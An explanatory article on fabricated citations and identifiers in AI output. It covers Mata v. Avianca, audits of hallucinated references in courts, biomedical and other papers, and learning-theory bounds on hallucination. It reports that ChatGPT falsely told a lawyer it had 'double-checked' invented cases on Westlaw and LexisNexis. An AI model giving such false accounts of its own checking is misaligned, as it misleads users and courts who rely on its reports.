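# Fabricated identifiers in professional AI output, and how to test what a system does when it is wrong

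## What is a fabricated identifier?

A fabricated identifier is a reference number or name produced by an AI language model that matches nothing in the official record, such as a court citation with no case behind it, a DOI that leads to no article, or a billing code that is not in the code book. Lawyers, doctors, researchers and programmers rely on identifiers to look things up, and models write fabricated ones in the same form and tone as real ones. The problem became widely known in 2023 through *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit in the federal court in Manhattan in which two lawyers relied on decisions that OpenAI's ChatGPT had made up.

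### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted legal authority for their argument that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. According to Judge Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, one of them, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He first told it to argue the point, and it replied with general statements but no cases. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and the chatbot "complied by making them up".

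On March 1, 2023 his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the result without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them, and listed seven. The court could not find several either and ordered copies. In April the two colleagues sent more ChatGPT output. One of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had the names of three real appellate judges, a docket number and a citation, 925 F.3d 1339, which means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. Its text began with a claim over the death of one Mr Varghese, then described a different Mr Varghese who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. The clerk of the appeals court named on the decision confirmed that the court had issued no such ruling. The two lawyers eventually conceded that six of the decisions did not exist.

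Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, reproduces the exchange. When he asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, the answer was yes, with the citation repeated. When he asked for the source, the reply contained an apology for earlier confusion and the claim that "upon double-checking" the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. He received the same assurance about the other cases. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison objected that the chatbot had not double-checked anything and had no way to do so. He explained that "yes, I double-checked" is simply a common human answer to that kind of question.

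The timing of the exchange is disputed because Schwartz gave two accounts of it. In his May affidavit, he implied that the assurances had misled him before he made at least one of the filings. In his June declaration, he said he had asked the questions after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth. Castel counted the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

On June 22, 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to send his order to Mata, and to send each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion a letter with a copy of that opinion. He faulted the lawyers for failing to check the cases, and above all for standing by them after their opponent and the court had questioned them. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

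### What a language model does

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a longer word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The model writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text so far and predicting again. It produces "925 F.3d 1339" the same way it produces the sentence around it, without looking anything up in the Federal Reporter. Many current systems can also search the web, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, still found many wrong DOIs and page numbers with search switched on.

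Hallucination is the usual name for fluent output that presents something false as fact, but researchers define its scope differently. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education papers, uses the word only when a reference contains verifiably fabricated details and repeated manual searches find no matching publication.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more information. When Willison used a single prompt to ask ChatGPT for a summary of *Varghese* in May 2023, it sometimes composed a realistic one and sometimes abstained, replying that it could find no information about the case.

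Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives each of a hundred citations 80% confidence, about eighty of them will be correct.

### Identifiers and registries

An identifier is a short string that points to exactly one thing in a record. Its registry is the authoritative record where anyone can look it up.

| Kind | Example | What it points to | Registry |
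|---|---|---|---|
| Case citation | 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 | *Mata v. Avianca* | Federal Supplement (a series of court reports) |
| Statute section | 11 U.S.C. § 362(a) | The automatic stay in bankruptcy | United States Code |
| DOI (digital object identifier) | 10.1038/171737a0 | Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA | Crossref |
| PubMed number | 13054692 | The same paper | PubMed |
| Diagnosis code | E11.9 | Type 2 diabetes without complications | ICD-10-CM (the US diagnosis code set) |
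| Ontology term number | HP:0001250 | Seizure | Human Phenotype Ontology |
| Package name | requests | A Python library for web requests | Python Package Index |

Most facts are still useful when they are slightly wrong, such as a city's population given as 510,000 when it is 500,000. Identifiers are not, because changing one digit can make them refer to something else. *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) gives an example from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of the signs of disease, in which HP:0001250 is seizure and HP:0001251 is ataxia (loss of coordination). Similarly, changing one digit of the code for type 2 diabetes, E11.9, can give E10.9, the code for type 1.

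A wrong string leads either to nothing or to something else, depending largely on how full the registry is. Almost every page of a law report falls inside some decision, so an invented case citation will usually lead to a real case. Page 1339 of volume 925, for example, falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court. Another of the fakes, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, had a docket number, a Federal Supplement citation and a Lexis number, which Castel traced to three unrelated cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that both Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one at the same citation.

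A failed lookup also does not prove that a model invented anything. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of references in AI survey papers, found 41 real works with faulty identifiers. In 30 of them the identifier led to a different work, and in five a DOI led nowhere. Two more carried numbers that the ACM, a computing society, displays as DOIs but that have no entry in the DOI system, so the lookup fails even though the citing authors made no mistake.

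### Four ways a reference can be wrong

A reference implies several claims, any of which can be false: that the work exists, that it has the listed authors and date, that the identifier leads to it, and that it supports the sentence citing it.

In this invented example, a registry lists an article by Okafor and Lindqvist, "Night shifts and dispensing errors" (2019), under the number 10.0000/jhp.1204. The article finds that hospital pharmacists make more errors after a third night shift in a row.

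| Error | What the model writes (all invented) | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Okafor and Lindqvist, "Fatigue in rural pharmacies" (2021), 10.0000/jhp.9907 | No such article, and the number leads nowhere |
| Misattached | The right authors, title and year, with 10.0000/jhp.1205 | The link works and opens an article on hand-washing |
| Corrupted details | The right title and number, but "Okafor and Lindgren (2016)" | The article exists, with a different co-author and year |
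| Unsupported | Everything correct, cited as proof that night shifts do not affect errors | The article says the opposite |

A single lookup exposes an identifier that doesn't exist. If the identifier belongs to a different work, the link still works, so someone has to compare the page that opens with the reference. Corrupted details are the mildest of the four errors, since a reader can usually still find the work. If a citation is accurate but the source doesn't support the claim, someone has to read the source to find the error.

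Real errors combine these. *Varghese* was an invented case with a misattached identifier. Its text cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a real 1996 Supreme Court decision, as a 2008 appeals-court ruling. It gave *In re PPI Enterprises* the correct citation but the wrong court. The citation to *In re Rimstat* had the right name and number, but the case concerns sanctions on lawyers under Rule 11, not bankruptcy stays, the subject at hand. Castel found that one of the real authorities in the March filing supported the lawyers' point and another partly did.

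Others define the categories differently. According to UNC Law Library, Lexis plans to label fictional citations, fictional case names on real but unrelated citations, fictional quotations from real cases and fictional holdings of real cases. Two of these labels cover unsupported citations, and none covers corrupted details. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference-checking tools, puts invalid identifiers and identifiers that belong to another work into a single class. Counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies state their definitions.

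### One hundred citations from NeurIPS 2025

The most detailed breakdown of which errors are common is in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), which classifies 100 false citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI research conference. The citations came from GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, describes how the company ran a tool over 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers to flag references that it could not find online. A staff member then checked each flag by hand. The company published 100 citations from 53 papers with a note on each, leaving out misspellings, dead links and other slips that a human could plausibly make.

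Ansari gave every citation a primary category for its most conspicuous fault and a secondary one for whatever else was wrong. By primary category:

- 66 were total fabrications, with invented authors, title and publication details.
- 27 mixed real and false details. One named a real paper but dropped two of its authors, added a stranger and moved it to another conference.
- 4 had a working identifier that led to a different paper.
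- 2 were unfilled templates, with "Firstname Lastname" as the author.
- 1 was a plausible title under the name of what seems to be a real researcher.

Another 29 citations had an identifier leading to an unrelated paper as their secondary fault. By this coding, a third of the citations had a working link or number that was no evidence the citation was real.

That third looks too high to me­asure against the published evidence.

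In the GPTZero notes that Ansari worked from, a preprint number leads to the wrong paper in about 13 cases, and a journal volume or article number does so in about five more. Ansari may have followed further links, but the notes alone support a count of roughly 18. The notes also fit the point about full and empty registries. The preprint server arXiv numbers its papers consecutively, so an invented number usually matches a real paper. In contrast, all four DOIs whose status the notes mention are fake or do not exist.

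Ansari's headline finding, that every one of the 100 citations failed in more than one way, deserves little weight because the coding procedure assigned every citation a secondary category, which almost guaranteed the result. The most common secondary fault, recorded for 63 citations, was a plausible-sounding title that belongs to no real paper, which is close to what inventing a paper means.

The 66% is also less certain than it looks. One of Ansari's examples of total fabrication is a reference to "Mineclip", attributed to Mehdi Azabou and others. The researchers who cited it later told GPTZero that they meant a real article by Azabou and colleagues, "Mine your own view", and that something had gone wrong when they generated the reference. The NeurIPS board suggested the same mechanism to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*: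 an author gives a model a partial description of a real paper and asks for a formatted reference. The board added that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. It is not known how many of the other 65 began as real papers or, since one person did all the coding, how often a second reader would have classified a reference differently.

AI probably caused most of these errors, though nobody watched the papers being written. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked four other computing conferences and found no untraceable citations in the 2021 proceedings but some in all four 2025 proceedings. It is less safe to generalise from the NeurIPS percentages, because they describe one field and one year, and 13 of the 100 citations come from a single paper. GPTZero reported finding hundreds but published 100, so the list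 is a selection, not a random sample. The tool flags only references that it cannot match to a source, so the data exclude correct references to real papers that do not support the claim.

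## How often do fabricated identifiers reach courts, journals and clients?

Courts around the world have issued more than 2,300 known decisions about AI-hallucinated material, most of them in the United States. In biomedicine, about one paper in 277 published in early 2026 cited at least one article that does not exist. According to the largest audit of research papers, there were about 147,000 invented references in 2025. No comparable figure exists for the reports that consultants write for clients.

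### Court decisions

Most of the court figures trace back to Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. He began collecting cases in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had 2,334 cases as of November 23, 2026.

Charlotin lists a decision only if it finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he makes some exceptions. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, for example, the court did not settle whether the plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations, but his own checking software found at least two.

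He counts decisions, so a brief with one fake case counts the same as a brief with thirty. Some entries involve no fabricated identifier; *Fahey v. Wally's Las Vegas*, for example, is included for five false quotations. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers either.

Vaquill, which sells legal data, downloaded the list on October 12, 2026, and found that 1,492 of its 2,184 decisions, or 68%, came from the United States. However, Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. Counts for Britain depend heavily on the definition of a case. The barrister Matthew Lee includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, and his UK list reached 100 in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published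 judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

Charlotin's list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December. Better searching could explain some of this growth, but eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) points out that it should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. It mostly hasn't. Vaquill counted 4 American decisions involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

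The number of cases started to fall during 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools.

The fall may be smaller than it looks, because decisions are often added to the list late. Subtracting the 2026 quarters from the total leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, but the list held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Decisions from the last two weeks of December can explain only some of the difference, so Charlotin must have added many older ones later. The latest quarters will probably gain late entries too.

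In contrast, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe the problem as steadily growing. They combined Charlotin's cases with others they found at Princeton, for a total of more than 1,000 filings. But they wrote in June, before most of the decline, and their graph shows a cumulative total, which cannot go down.

### Who files them

Most of the known American cases involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill counted 885 decisions involving self-represented litigants (60%) and 587 involving lawyers. Liu and colleagues write that the self-represented share has risen every year, but the recent rise has been small. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) found 160 self-represented cases (58%) and 114 lawyer cases on the same list in October 2025, a year before Vaquill's count.

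These litigants rarely have access to the commercial databases where they could check a case, and often do not know that AI can make one up. They have also become more common. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after it.

Pfefferkorn looked up the firms behind the 114 lawyer cases. Of 129 firms and government offices, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, as she notes, so these figures don't show that lawyers in small firms make the mistake more often. Her list also includes K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, which each have more than 1,000 lawyers.

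ChatGPT was involved in 18 of the 34 cases where Pfefferkorn could identify the tool. Avoiding ChatGPT does not remove the risk, since roughly 30 to 40 entries in Vaquill's later count named products sold to lawyers, including Westlaw and Lexis. In *Gharavi v. Google*, the court declined to punish a lawyer who had cited a non-existent case, because the lawyer had got it from Bloomberg Law.

### Biomedical papers

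Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the main biomedical audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They used PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles, and took the 2.5 million open-access papers added between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces their account of the method:

1. They extracted 125.6 million references and kept the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed number. The rest were mostly websites, books and reports.
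2. They looked up each number in PubMed and Crossref and compared the record with the title and other details in the paper's reference list.
3. Software removed mismatches caused by garbled text. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then removed those that looked like formatting differences, such as a shortened title.
4. They searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex (a catalogue of scholarly works) and Google Scholar. If a title appeared in none of them, they classified the reference as fabricated. If it did appear, they recorded an ordinary reference error, which here means a misattached identifier.

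The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries without seeing the system's results. Their checks gave a precision of 91%, so about one in eleven references the system flags as fabricated is probably a false alarm. The researchers did not measure how many fabrications the system missed.

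CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 91% of affected papers had one or two fabricated references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of these were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not checked the output of an AI tool (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). But a 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery had 18 fabricated references out of 30, with real urologists listed as the authors. Review articles, which doctors often use to get an overview of the evidence, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers.

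AI may not have caused all of these fabrications. CIDRAP also describes signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. For instance, the same two authors published 11 papers in one surgical journal that together had 15 fabricated references.

### Research papers in other fields

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, covered more fields with a different method. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, drawn from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities) and a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central articles.

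Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in two large catalogues of scholarly works, used a language model to remove items that were not academic references, and tried Google Scholar for the remaining titles. Some real references still had no match because of typing errors, badly extracted text or obscure publications. The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they treated that share as ordinary error and attributed the increase above it to AI.

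Suppose, as a made-up example, that the search failed on 1.0% of references before ChatGPT and on 1.4% in 2025. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives an estimate that 0.4% of all references in 2025 were hallucinated. This method estimates the overall share of references invented by AI, excluding ordinary errors, but it cannot show whether a particular unmatched reference was invented.

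By August 2025, the estimated rate of fabricated references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues assumed the trend would continue to December and estimated 146,932 fabricated references for the year. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they scaled up from a sample, so the last few digits mean very little.

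The fabrications are spread across many papers, with few in each. Rates are highest in social science and computer science, and higher where abstracts show more signs of AI writing. Small teams and less experienced authors are more affected. On arXiv, last-named authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last-named authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, they had published 27% fewer.

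Researchers credited with non-existent work tend to be prominent already. Real researchers named in hallucinated arXiv references had on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

*Testing Our Foundations*, a small hand-checked study, also records an increase, from 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing-education conference, to 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

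### Why the two audits give such different totals

The totals of 4,046 and 146,932 differ partly because they cover different papers and years. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compare the two designs in detail. The main differences are:

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Biomedical, January 2023 to February 2026 | Four archives in many fields, from 2020 to 2025 |
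| References | 97.1 million, all with a PubMed number | 111 million, with or without an identifier |
| What counts | A mismatched reference whose title is in no database | The rise in unmatched titles above the earlier level |
| Result | 4,046 found over three years | 146,932 estimated for 2025 |

But coverage can't fully explain the gap, which is just as striking within PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues' sampled articles there have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the rate Topaz and colleagues found at the end of 2025, which was 51 per 10,000 papers.

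The PubMed number is probably the main reason. An article that does not exist has no PubMed number, so the Topaz audit can include it only if its reference gives a real article's number. The audit presumably excludes many invented references at the first step because they have no number. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article suspected that publishers' software adds many of the wrong numbers when it tries to match references to PubMed automatically. The commenter also described a 2025 materials-science paper with at least nine apparently invented references, one of which listed "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors. The audit could not have caught that paper because PubMed does not index the journal.

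The two teams also accepted different risks of error. Topaz and colleagues discarded doubtful cases to avoid labelling real references as fabricated. Zhao and colleagues counted the whole increase since 2022, which could include references that became harder to match for other reasons, such as new publications the catalogues had not yet listed. They report that several alternative checks gave similar results.

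Their method can also miss invented references. If Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, they treat the work as real, so an invented reference that other authors copy will eventually be counted as real. They found a growing number of such entries in Google Scholar, which have citations but no actual publication.

The Topaz figure is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is a better guide to the scale of the problem but is much less certain.

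Both teams saw the steepest rise begin in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues pointed to the delay between submission and publication, but that can't be the main reason, because Zhao and colleagues saw the same timing in preprints, which authors post without waiting for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause may be newer AI tools that search for literature and add citations automatically.

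### Reports for clients and governments

The best-known consulting case is from Australia. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

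In June, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a KPMG publication about AI was full of AI hallucinations. In late 2025, Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity.

These are only the cases that somebody noticed. The opposing side has a reason to check a court filing, and software can search a published paper's reference list. Most consulting reports go only to the client, who may never look up a footnote.

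### Sanctions, rules and bans

Courts usually impose fairly small penalties on lawyers. The median was $3,000 across the 158 American lawyer entries in which Vaquill found a dollar amount. The largest was about $110,000, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were meant to support. The court called this a cover-up. Self-represented litigants can face large bills too. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes an order for a plaintiff to pay more than $66,000 in the other side's legal fees, though the judge was also responding to wider bad-faith litigation.

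Some courts have added rules. One state has a new requirement that filings verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library. In a standing order, the federal trial court for southern Texas warns lawyers and self-represented litigants to check AI output, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The federal appeals court for the same region considered a certification rule for AI use but decided against it.

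Badalova and Mayr cite a 2026 *Nature* report that arXiv will ban researchers who use hallucinated references. They also note that ACL, a leading language technology conference, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers it had accepted for 2026, and issued a statement on rejecting such papers.

Journals have done less. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the Topaz audit. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of major medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. But Topaz would retract only papers whose fake references are central to their conclusions, and correct the rest.

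Automatic screening is not yet reliable enough to settle cases on its own. Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references, 71 of which were real and correct. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of those 71.

### The missing denominator

These figures don't show how likely an AI-assisted document is to contain a fabricated identifier. To calculate that, we would also need to know how many people used AI and how many of their documents had no fabricated identifiers. If AI use doubled while the share of AI-assisted documents with fabricated identifiers fell by a quarter, the number of such documents would still rise by half.

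There are only hints about how many court filings use AI, which we would need to know to calculate how often those filings contain fabricated identifiers. TechSpot reports that researchers sampled 1,600 complaints and flagged more than 18% of those from 2026 as likely to contain AI-generated text. If that share is roughly typical, AI-assisted filings far outnumber the known hallucination cases. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, gives a figure of 633,000 pending federal civil cases in 2025.

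Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park studied millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations after AI arrived, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6% of citations were defective in every period, including the years when only humans could have made the mistakes.

This is good evidence that fake cases do not now make up a large share of legal citations, but weaker evidence against a small increase. A rise of 0.4 percentage points, similar to the one on arXiv, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation around 6%. The data also end before 2026, the year with the most known cases. Zhao and colleagues expect legal filings to have a higher rate of such errors than science, but nobody has yet shown this.

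Undetected errors, by contrast, make the counts too low. A fake case enters Charlotin's list only if somebody checks the citation and a judge then writes about it. Between them, the two scientific audits miss most references to books and websites, fabricated references that use a real title, and every real article that does not support the sentence citing it. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI citations to real work are the bigger problem, and that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

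## Why do models invent identifiers?

Identifiers have a regular form and arbitrary contents. A language model learns the form from every example in its training text, so it can always produce something that looks right. To get the digits right, it must have stored that particular string, and most identifiers appear in the training text too rarely for that, if at all. A theorem published in *Nature* in 2026 makes part of this argument precise, and experiments with medical codes and academic references largely support it.

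### How a model writes a code

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) number for seizure is HP:0001250. GPT-4 and many similar models split long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so when asked for this one, they write it in about five steps: "HP", ":", "000", "125" and "0".

The first two steps are easy because every HPO number starts that way. The third is fairly easy too. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) found that 34% of HPO numbers begin with 000, so those digits are a reasonable guess for any symptom.

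The last four digits of HP:0001250, the code for seizure, are arbitrary. Nothing about seizures makes 1250 a more natural number than 7316. If "seizure" often appeared next to HP:0001250 in the training text, the model gives "125" a high probability at the fourth step. Otherwise it spreads the probability over many groups of digits and still outputs one of them. The result has the right prefix and length, but it belongs to another symptom or to none. A model could avoid this by declining at the start, but most of the tests developers use give no credit for declining.

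Case citations follow a slightly more predictable pattern. *Varghese*, the best-known fake in *Mata v. Avianca*, was dated 2019 and cited to volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, which does contain decisions from 2019. Volumes come out in order, so a model can learn which volumes go with which years, but the page number has no such connection to the case.

Invented references to articles show the same mixture. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example from marketing in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent 2010 article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". At least two of the listed authors' surnames, the first half of the title and the journal name all appear in real publications, but in different ones.

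*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) compared eight citation styles and found that the style had almost no effect on how often any part of a reference was wrong. Models got author lists and DOIs right least often. When asked for 15 references at once, they gave the correct authors less than 14% of the time. Authors' names are arbitrary in the same sense as digits, since a title does not determine who wrote the paper.

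### The "is it valid?" problem

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, study the problem using learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can learn from examples. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they prove that if a model would do badly at recognising valid statements, it must also do badly at writing them.

The recognition task divides all plausible statements of some kind into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half of the test items are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often each appears in the training text. The other half are errors drawn at random from E, each equally likely.

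To use a language model as the judge, look up the probability it gives to each statement. If that is more than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, count the statement as judged valid. The share of test items that this judge gets wrong is err_iiv, for "is it valid?". The chance that the model produces an error when it writes is err. Theorem 1 is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The first correction, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is tiny for most identifiers, because each item has one right number and a great many wrong ones. The second, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output made up of statements the judge accepts, taken together, and those statements' share of the training text. Requiring δ to be small is a weaker condition than calibration in the usual sense, which compares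 confidence with correctness at every level of confidence.

Suppose, for example, that a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the judge rejects them all. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

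The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a judge can make:

1. **Accepting an error.** The model must give this error a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the error at least that often. In the test, the same error has a weight of only half of 1/|E|, because all the errors together make up half the items. The writing error is therefore at least twice the judging error.
2. **Rejecting a valid statement.** Suppose the rejected valid statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its output also consists of statements below the threshold. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must be errors, which is again twice the judging error.

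Adding the two cases gives the theorem. The second case contributes both correction terms, |V|/|E| for the valid statements below the threshold and δ for imperfect calibration.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, which would be consistent with the theorem. If such replies made up 5% of the training text but 100% of the model's output, δ would be 0.95 and the bound would fall to zero. But pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes δ towards zero. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, the model could make better predictions by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down. Training should find such an easy improvement.

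Theorem 1 therefore applies to pretrained, calibrated models. Developers then train a model further to turn it into an assistant, which can make it less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues think it should, since a model that no longer hallucinated would have to be poorly calibrated in their sense. The theorem explains where the tendency to invent comes from, but it does not set a minimum error rate for a finished product.

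### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 does not establish how hard the recognition task is. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate this difficulty with the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples, N.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a librarian reads 1,000 references and finds that 200 of them are to works that came up only once. By Turing's estimate, about a fifth of the references she reads next will be to works she has not yet seen. Similarly, the singleton rate estimates how often a model will face a question whose answer was never in its training data.

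In the theory, a model can perfectly memorise every fact it saw once (the singletons). The errors come from facts it never saw, and the number of singletons only indicates how many of those there are. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that a random answer absent from the training data can be treated as if it were chosen after training finished, so nothing the model learned could have helped.

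Theorem 3 turns this into a bound. Write sr for the singleton rate and |E_c| for the number of possible wrong answers to question c. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| refers to the question with the fewest possible wrong answers.

With 10^8 training facts, 20% of them seen once, and a very large number of possible wrong answers, the second term is almost zero. The natural logarithm of 10^8 is about 18.4, so the numerator is 35 + 110.5, or 145.5. Dividing by the square root of 10^8 (10,000) gives about 0.015. The error rate is therefore at least 0.2 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18.5% for a perfectly calibrated model.

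The theorem also has an upper bound. A method that memorises every answer it has seen, and otherwise picks at random or abstains as often as the training data do, is calibrated and has an error rate of at most about 20.1%. So in this example, the lowest error rate a calibrated model could have is between 18.5% and 20.1%. But with only 10,000 training facts, the correction is 0.90 and the lower bound is useless.

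The result rests on several assumptions:

- The training data contain no errors.
- Each question has one correct answer, random and unrelated to all the others, with only one way to write it. Abstaining also counts as valid.
- People ask questions in the same proportions as the questions occur in the training data.
- The model has nothing but its training data, so it cannot search.
- δ is small, which is plausible after pretraining but not after further training.

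Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be even higher when the training data contain mistakes, when a fact can be written in several ways, or when users ask different questions. Dropping the assumption that answers are random lowers the expected error rate, because the model can learn from any pattern in them. They also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, calibration and the singleton rate.

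### Arbitrary codes and meaningful ones

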